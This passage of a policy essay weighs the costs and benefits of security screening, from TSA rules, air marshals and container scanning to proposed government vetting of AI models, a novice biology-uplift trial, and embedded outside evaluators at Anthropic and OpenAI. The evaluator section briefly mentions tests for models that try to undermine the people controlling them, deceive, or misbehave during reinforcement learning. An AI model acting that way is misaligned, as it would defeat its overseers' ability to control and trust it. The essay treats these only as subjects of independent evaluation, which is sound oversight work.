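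Mueller and Stewart also doubt that voters punish politicians for relaxing the rules. There has been little public protest about letting passengers carry short scissors on American flights, which has been allowed since 2005, or about letting PreCheck members keep their shoes on. However, an attempt to allow more small knives failed in 2013, so officials have some basis for fearing a backlash.

A large enough loss can justify almost any measure on paper. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* argues that officials focus on the worst case and neglect its likelihood. The formula limits the effect of a large loss somewhat, because the loss is still multiplied by R. Even if an attack cost $200 billion and air marshals removed 2 per cent of the risk, they would break even only if an attack happened about every three years. Mueller and Stewart accept that preventing a nuclear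 attack on a city could justify heavy spending, but they would spend the money on tracking nuclear material, because guards and barriers are of little use against an atomic bomb.

### Costs that no budget includes

The TSA's budget doesn't include the time passengers spend waiting. The agency once aimed for an average wait of ten minutes, according to *An assessment of the impacts of inspection times*. If each of the 906.7 million passengers in 2025 had waited that long, they would have lost about 151 million hours. At an assumed $30 an hour, that time is worth $4.5 billion, or more than a third of the TSA's budget.

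Some travellers avoid the wait by staying at home or driving. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, measured this using a sample of one in ten domestic tickets from 1999 to 2003. Airports began screening all hold bags on different dates, so the researchers could compare airports that had started with those that had not. They could also compare passengers who began their journey at an airport with those only changing planes there, whose bags were not screened again.

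Bag screening cut the number of passengers starting their journeys by about 6 per cent overall and 9 per cent at the fifty busiest airports. The number of passengers changing planes did not fall in the same way, so fares, timetables or the economy are unlikely to have been responsible. The fall was larger on short trips, where driving is easier. Evidently the inconvenience of screening put off more travellers than the reassurance attracted. Replacing private passenger screeners with federal ones had almost no effect on passenger numbers.

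Driving is much more dangerous than flying. Blalock and colleagues estimated very roughly that the switch to driving caused more than 100 road deaths. Stewart and Mueller cite the same research for 500 or more deaths a year, and the two estimates may cover different periods. At $6.5 million a life, 100 deaths would be a loss of $650 million and 500 a loss of $3.25 billion. Both death estimates are much less certain than the fall in passengers, because they depend on how many of the missing passengers drove and how far.

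A later study, *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009), gave higher death tolls, which are often blamed on airport security. It attributed 327 driving deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps 2,300 in all, to travellers' response to the attacks. Another summary of the study gives 344 a month and about 2,170 in all. The researchers controlled for weather, road conditions and existing trends, but they had no unaffected airports for comparison because the attacks affected the whole country at once.

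These deaths reflect fear of flying as well as dislike of queues, so they should not be counted against screening. They also offer some support for reassurance, because a measure that persuaded frightened people to fly again could have saved lives without stopping any terrorists, provided it did not make the queues much longer.

### Scanning every sea container

In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring foreign ports to scan every container bound for the United States with imaging equipment and radiation detectors before loading it, starting in July 2012. This was so expensive that the government never fully carried out the law. The main fear was that terrorists would hide a nuclear weapon in ordinary freight. American customs officers already used cargo records to pick out suspicious containers, so the law's benefit was the extra security from scanning the rest.

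GAO told Congress in 2012 that none of the foreign ports in the trial programme had managed to scan every container. Three fairly quiet ports had scanned between 54 and 86 per cent, while two larger ones had not kept the rate above 5 per cent. Many containers move from one ship to another without passing through a gate where a scanner could be installed.

The law allowed the homeland security secretary to postpone the deadline by two years at a time. Janet Napolitano did so in 2012, saying that scanning everything would slow trade and that many ports were not laid out for it. Her department estimated that equipping nearly 700 ports would cost about $16 billion. Later secretaries renewed the extension for similar reasons.

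Spread over ten years, $16 billion is $1.6 billion a year, excluding staff and delays. If a nuclear explosion in a port would cost $1 trillion and full scanning removed 10 per cent of the risk, scanning would break even if there would otherwise be one attack about every 60 years. If it removed only 1 per cent, the break-even rate would be one about every six years. The lower figure may well be closer, since smugglers could shield the weapon or bring it in on a small boat. The repeated waivers were therefore reasonable, although changing the law would have been more honest.

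### The price of vetting AI models

Government spending would be a small part of the burden of screening AI models. Even the $100 million a year that Sexton wants for CAISI is less than a tenth of what air marshals cost. Critics of vetting worry more about delay, the advantage vetting gives to large companies and the loss of a model's defensive uses while officials examine it.

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, makes several of these objections for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that even developers cannot predict everything a model will do, so a certificate might reduce some risks but would give the public "a false sense of security". Anthropic or OpenAI could easily bear the cost of getting one, but a new competitor would struggle to. If compliance cost $5 million, for example, it would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue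 of a company earning $10 billion a year, but a tenth of the funds of a start-up that had raised $50 million. A rule that covered only the most capable models would spare most start-ups, but not one that was about to catch up with the leading developers.

Lyons would rely on companies' own testing, backed by lawsuits when a product does harm. Anthropic discovered the hacking abilities of its Mythos model without a government mandate. It held the model back from the public and let a small group of companies use it to strengthen their defences. The longer officials keep such a model from defenders, the more time criminals have to find software flaws first. Giving trusted partners early access reduces this risk, but only for those partners.

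Screening also has a political cost. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, points out that a government that controls a product's release can demand concessions from its maker. He notes that China's registration of AI services grew from a light requirement into a licensing regime, and he prefers voluntary testing by CAISI. But the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed that a voluntary system doesn't remove this danger. Rasser would write safeguards against political and industry capture into the law. He would also have allied countries recognise one another's reviews, which could spare developers from repeating tests in each country.

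Supporters of vetting can reply that the possible losses are far larger than these costs. Lyons himself writes that the abilities of Mythos could be "catastrophic in the wrong hands", but he doesn't weigh that catastrophe against the cost of vetting. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. No AI company could pay damages on that scale, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

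Suppose, for illustration, that vetting costs $1 billion a year, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and vetting removes 10 per cent of the risk. Vetting then breaks even if the chance of a catastrophe without it is 1 per cent a year. If reviews instead delayed ten models a year by a month each, and each delay cost users $1 billion, the yearly cost would be $10 billion and the break-even chance would be 10 per cent.

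| Risk reduction | Break-even at $1 billion a year | Break-even at $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% a year | 10% a year |
| 1% | 10% a year | One catastrophe a year |
| 0.1% | One catastrophe a year | Ten a year |

Vetting that removes only 0.1 per cent of the risk would be a waste of money even at the lower cost, because it would be worth paying for only if a catastrophe happened every year, which is clearly unrealistic. Vetting that removes 10 per cent would be a bargain for anyone who puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at a few per cent. People who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about vetting if they expect it to remove different amounts of risk.

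### Why the risk reduction is so uncertain

R is the least known term in the calculation for AI, because nobody has measured how much harm any system for vetting AI models prevents. Economists can estimate the cost of a delay, and past pandemics and cyberattacks give some idea of the losses. The chance of an attack is also very uncertain, but the break-even method requires an estimate of R and not of that chance.

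One way to estimate R is to break it into parts. Suppose that half of the expected harm would come from models that the rules cover, that tests detect 80 per cent of the dangerous ones, that the resulting safeguards stop half of the attackers, and that half of those stopped can't use another model. Multiplying these gives an R of 10 per cent. If each of the four estimates is twice as high as it should be, the true R is 0.6 per cent. At a cost of $1 billion a year, the break-even chance of a catastrophe then rises from 1 to 16 per cent.

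The benefit of vetting is the risk it removes beyond what existing precautions already remove. Air marshals did badly in Stewart and Mueller's calculation partly because other defences already stopped most hijackers. If companies' own tests find most dangers, as Lyons believes, government tests will find few new ones. But a government veto could add a great deal if commercial pressure leads companies to ignore what they find.

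R also depends on how much harm a model adds to what people could do without it. Researchers can measure this by giving similar groups of people the same task, one group with AI and one without. GAO's covert tests of chatbots did not include this comparison.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

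Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and judged their samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse, but the result was striking because the models had beaten experts on written biology tests. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences, which novices would struggle to notice.

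The AI group did better in other ways. About 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the other group, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

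This estimate puts a limit on R. If a model makes an attacker's success 1.4 times as likely, removing the model prevents about 30 per cent of the successes among attackers who would have used it. At the top of the range, 2.62, removal prevents about 62 per cent. These percentages assume that the same number of people would try either way, but a helpful model might encourage more people to start. They also apply to single tasks. Somebody making a real weapon would have to complete many tasks and obtain the materials, which the trial supplied.

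So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

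The result also doesn't show how much later models would help. The models the novices used are more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held the AI group back. Users are also becoming more skilled. These novices had only four hours of training with AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, which might involve better tools or a more experienced user. A regulator could repeat the trial every year or so with more people and newer models. That would surely cost a small fraction of $1 billion, and it would replace one of the guesses in R with a measurement.

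## Why weak screening persists and how oversight can correct it

Agencies often keep a security measure for years without finding out how much risk it removes, even when a trial would be cheap. The people in charge usually have little to gain from the answer, and some could lose their jobs over it. For example, the American rule that made air passengers take off their shoes lasted nearly nineteen years, although there were reasons to doubt it from the start.

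### The shoe rule, 2006 to 2025

On 22 December 2001 a British man named Richard Reid tried to light a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami, and passengers and crew overpowered him. For some years after, American screeners checked the shoes of only some passengers. The TSA began making nearly everyone take their shoes off in August 2006, a few days after British police arrested the liquid-bomb plotters, whose plot did not involve shoes.

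The Associated Press reported that month that a 2005 Homeland Security study had found X-ray images inadequate for detecting explosives. The TSA answered that an X-ray could still show whether someone had tampered with a shoe. That was true of tampering that left wires or a hollow heel, but it suggests that the rule worked mainly against unskilled bomb-makers.

The TSA later made exceptions for young children, people aged 75 and over, and PreCheck members. It also tried four machines for scanning shoes on passengers' feet and had rejected them all by 2012. On 8 July 2025 Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended the rule, saying that better technology and other layers of security had made it unnecessary. She gave no detection rates for checkpoints with or without the rule, so the public never learned whether it had worked or whether dropping it was safe.

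A rough calculation suggests that the rule was a poor bargain, though perhaps not an absurd one. If 900 million passengers a year each lose 20 seconds, the total is five million hours, worth $150 million at $30 an hour. Suppose a successful bombing causes a loss of $25 billion. If the rule removed a tenth of the risk from shoe bombs, it would break even if there would otherwise be one such attack every 17 years. But a bomber who can't use his shoes may hide the explosive in his underwear, as one did in 2009. If the rule removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would break even only if there would otherwise be an attack about every 20 months.

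### Who takes the blame and who gets paid

Suppose a security rule costs passengers $150 million a year, and dropping it would raise the yearly chance of a $25 billion attack by one in 1,000. The expected extra loss is $25 million a year, so the public would be much better off without the rule. But the official who dropped it would get almost none of that benefit, and would run a small risk every year of being blamed for letting a bomber through.

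Officials do occasionally lose their jobs over queues. After failing its covert tests in 2015, the TSA searched passengers more thoroughly and sent fewer of them through the quick lanes. By the following spring people were missing flights, and in May 2016 the agency removed its head of security operations. But that happened only after queues had reached an hour or more, and nobody gets fired over a delay of 20 seconds.

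Rules are also easier to add than to remove. In an emergency the TSA can impose a rule overnight, and few people will ask for proof that it works. Anyone who wants to remove it has to show that nothing bad will follow, which is nearly impossible when attacks are so rare. When the TSA tried to allow small knives in 2013, flight attendants' unions and several airlines campaigned against the change until the agency gave up. The flight attendants had a reasonable case, since they would have faced any passenger who used a knife as a weapon, but the passengers who wanted to carry penknives had no organized group to campaign for them.

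The TSA also judges its own work. It writes the rules, carries out most of the searches and decides which of its own test results to release. It can publicise the guns its officers find and keep its failure rate secret. Even an honest manager faces an awkward choice, because admitting that a programme is failing reflects badly on the person who runs it.

Companies that sell screening equipment have a financial interest in more screening. After the failed Detroit bombing of 2009, Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, called for more body scanners. His consulting firm's clients included Rapiscan, a scanner manufacturer. Chertoff had also favoured scanners in office, so he might have said the same without that client. But no company stood to make money by arguing that a cheaper measure would be enough. Firms that sell certificates have a reason to be lenient, because a customer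 they refuse may go to a less strict rival.

### Private or federal screeners

Many critics of the TSA want private companies to do the screening. Contractors already do it at 20 US airports, including San Francisco's, under the Screening Partnership Program, according to NPR's *TSA's new 'Gold+' program looks to increase private security screening at airports*. The TSA controls the equipment and oversees the contracts, but under a newer scheme called TSA Gold+, contractors would also be responsible for the equipment. Wimbish (2026), in *TSA Privatization Returns Airport Security to a Dangerous Past*, reports that the first three airports, in Charleston, Des Moines and Tampa, will switch in 2027.

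The White House expects to save about $52 million, less than half a per cent of the TSA's budget, by privatising screeners and making small airports join the older programme. The agency also promises shorter waits but has not explained how Gold+ would achieve them. Everett Kelley, who leads the TSA officers' union, told NPR that contractors' staff would earn less and that the government would give up direct control of its most sensitive equipment. The head of Dallas Fort Worth airport, which has federal screeners, said federal and private screening had both been safe for 25 years and that airports should be able to choose between them.

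Senators Mike Lee and Tommy Tuberville would go further with their Abolish the TSA Act, which would close the agency and have private companies screen passengers under FAA oversight. In Daleo's *Abolish the TSA?*, John Pistole, who ran the TSA from 2010 to 2014, replied that private screeners could "miss things at a much higher rate". Other experts feared a return to low wages and high turnover, and worse access to intelligence.

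The record before 2001 supports part of that reply. Wimbish points out that all 19 September 11 hijackers got through privately run checkpoints, and contracts tended to go to the lowest bidder. But the FAA's rules at the time allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches, so well-paid federal officers who followed those rules would have let such knives through too.

More recent evidence doesn't show that private screeners are worse. In test results that *USA Today* reported in 2007, San Francisco's private screeners did far better than federal screeners in Los Angeles and Chicago. In 2012 GAO compared airports in the partnership programme with others and found some differences in performance, but could not attribute them solely to who employed the screeners. Pay, training and supervision probably matter more than the employer. Contractors could still recreate the old problems if they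 win contracts by cutting wages, so contracts should set minimum standards for pay, training and supervision.

Canada separates the regulation of airport screening from its operation. Its transport department writes the rules, and a state-owned company runs the checkpoints using private contractors. The TSA does both jobs at most American airports. If it only wrote the rules and tested the screeners, it would find poor results easier to publish, because the failures would be another organisation's. It might still protect a contractor it had chosen, so outsiders should run some of the tests.

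Separating oversight from screening isn't enough if the regulator is weak. The FAA did not employ the screeners before 2001, and its tests showed that they missed a lot. Congress told the agency in 1996 to start certifying screening companies, but it had not finished the necessary rule by September 2001. The Abolish the TSA Act would return oversight to the FAA, so its sponsors need to explain why the agency would do better this time.

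### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers mostly test their own models, which puts them in much the same position as the TSA. In the autumn of 2026, two developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, on terms each developer had negotiated with its evaluators.

Anthropic began by giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gives six METR employees equipment and workspace and can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the METR employees publish.

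A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo is checking whether models try to undermine the people controlling them, and Transluce is reviewing the company's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

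| Evaluator | Staff and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Employee-like | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and records; pre-approved employees | OpenAI can ask for redactions; Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
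| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September, but OpenAI's terms fall well short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

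The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious limit, since the models that most worry people at these companies are not available to the public. Transluce will send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the managers will see them. It will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can likewise explain how each restriction affected its conclusions. These rights are valuable because they let readers tell whether the evaluators found no problems or were unable to look for them.

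Where the terms are public, the evaluators do not work for fees. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs but does not pay it. Anthropic did not pay METR for its autumn assessment but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, favours a network of research institutes with their own computing power and funds.

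Access probably gives the companies more influence over evaluators than free computing does. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff. The first point is correct, and only a law could change it. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to displease it.

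### A clearinghouse to assign the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that companies no longer choose their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign each one an auditor. The industry would still pay for the audits, but an auditor could be tough on one developer without losing its next job.

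Factories in Gujarat, India, provide good evidence for this idea. They used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, half of the factories, chosen at random, got their auditors by lottery instead. Those auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for one pollutant broke the limit, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

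Those factories could not opt out, but an AI company that expected a bad result could presumably decline to join the clearinghouse. The scheme would work much better if customers, insurers or the law demanded an audit. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than a measurement of whether a model is deceptive. A clearinghouse in the federal government would also be open to political pressure. Its proposers want accredited private auditors partly for this reason, because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

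CAISI has an older kind of conflict of interest. Hatheway notes that it calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" within the government, which is an odd role for an examiner. The FAA had a similar problem until 1996, when Congress removed its duty to promote the airlines it regulated.

### Friends, spouses and effective altruists

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR says that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that it takes no funding from the leading developers, but it has disclosed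 that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

People in the field rightly point out that the field has always been small and that former employees know best how to test these models. This is a better reason to hire them than to let them assess their friends' work. An evaluator could require staff to disclose personal ties and wait a year or two before assessing a former employer. OpenAI's protocol has a section on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

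Critics also object to the evaluators' beliefs. Some evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members think AI could destroy humanity. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that such beliefs are leading would-be regulators to keep AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly" and to keep the public ignorant of how it works.

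Friendship would tend to bias METR towards playing down the danger and ideology towards exaggerating it, but METR's published work doesn't fit either pattern very well. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's claim that one risk was very low. Anthropic had even counted a missing survey answer as a no. METR still agreed with the claim because of other evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

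Shared beliefs may have more influence on which questions evaluators ask. People who fear that AI will escape human control will study that first, while Hatheway also wants research on privacy and the reliability of information. The best protection is several evaluators with different backgrounds. Anthropic has made a start by also engaging SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

### What secrecy protects

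In most examinations, candidates know the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. AI testing could work the same way, with the questions hidden so that developers can't tune their models to the test. But if the rules, the pass mark and the results are hidden too, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed, what it passed or whether its competitors faced the same standard. The public is in roughly that position with the unpublished federal framework.

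The one decent argument for a secret pass mark is that developers might train models to score just below a public one. In Gujarat, auditors reported many readings just under the legal limit, but the experiment fixed that by changing how auditors were chosen and paid, while the limit stayed public. China also publishes the refusal rates it requires of chatbots.

Results are harder to disclose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up competitors. This reason is partly commercial, but it is also about safety if faster competitors would make AI development more dangerous. Redactions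 had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make "it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, argued that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it private. He seems right. If Anthropic fears leaks, a few technical experts could read the report on its premises and advise the committee.

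Confidential reading lets only a few people check the evidence, and they can't explain publicly what they saw. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues for publishing as much as possible. Cotra writes that shared evidence lets developers copy each other's safety methods and brings in scientists who don't profit from faster progress. It also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. By that standard, METR's autumn assessment was only a partial success, though METR was not at fault.

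### Tests, deadlines and expiry dates

Covert testing by outsiders is the best remedy when an agency evaluates its own screening. The homeland security inspector general and GAO have both done such testing, and GAO tested chatbots using only ordinary accounts. But testers posing as customers can test only what a company sells. Testing its internal models requires the company's permission or a law that mandates access.

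Published failure rates would put pressure on agencies to improve, provided that outsiders choose the tests. If agencies chose them, the easiest way to lower the failure rate would be to pick less demanding tests. Investigators would also need to run about 200 tests before a change and 200 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20 to 10 per cent. A single national figure would be of little help to attackers, especially if it were published some months late and left out which hiding places had worked.

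Inspectors can keep a weakness secret and still press for its repair by setting a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. An airport weakness may take longer to fix, and publishing how to exploit it would be reckless. Inspectors could instead tell Congress about the weakness privately and, if the agency missed its deadline, announce that publicly. The TSA faced no such pressure when it left nine known weaknesses unresolved. An AI developer could get a shorter deadline for a faulty filter than for a fault that requires retraining the model.

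Expiry dates deal with the problem that rules are easier to add than to remove. Had the shoe rule expired every three years unless the TSA renewed it, officials would have had to justify it six times before 2025. An official afraid to abolish the rule might have been willing to let it lapse. But renewal can become a formality, as the repeated postponements of container scanning show, so somebody outside the agency should report on the evidence before each renewal.

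Automatic expiry can also end a useful rule by accident. An American law that protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, because Congress was deadlocked over the budget. Expiry therefore suits rules that an agency imposes in an emergency, such as the shoe rule. For a permanent system of AI testing, a mandatory outside review every year or two would be safer, with the system staying in force meanwhile. Individual thresholds and tests could still expire, since a test that is hard for models in 2026 may be useless by 2028.
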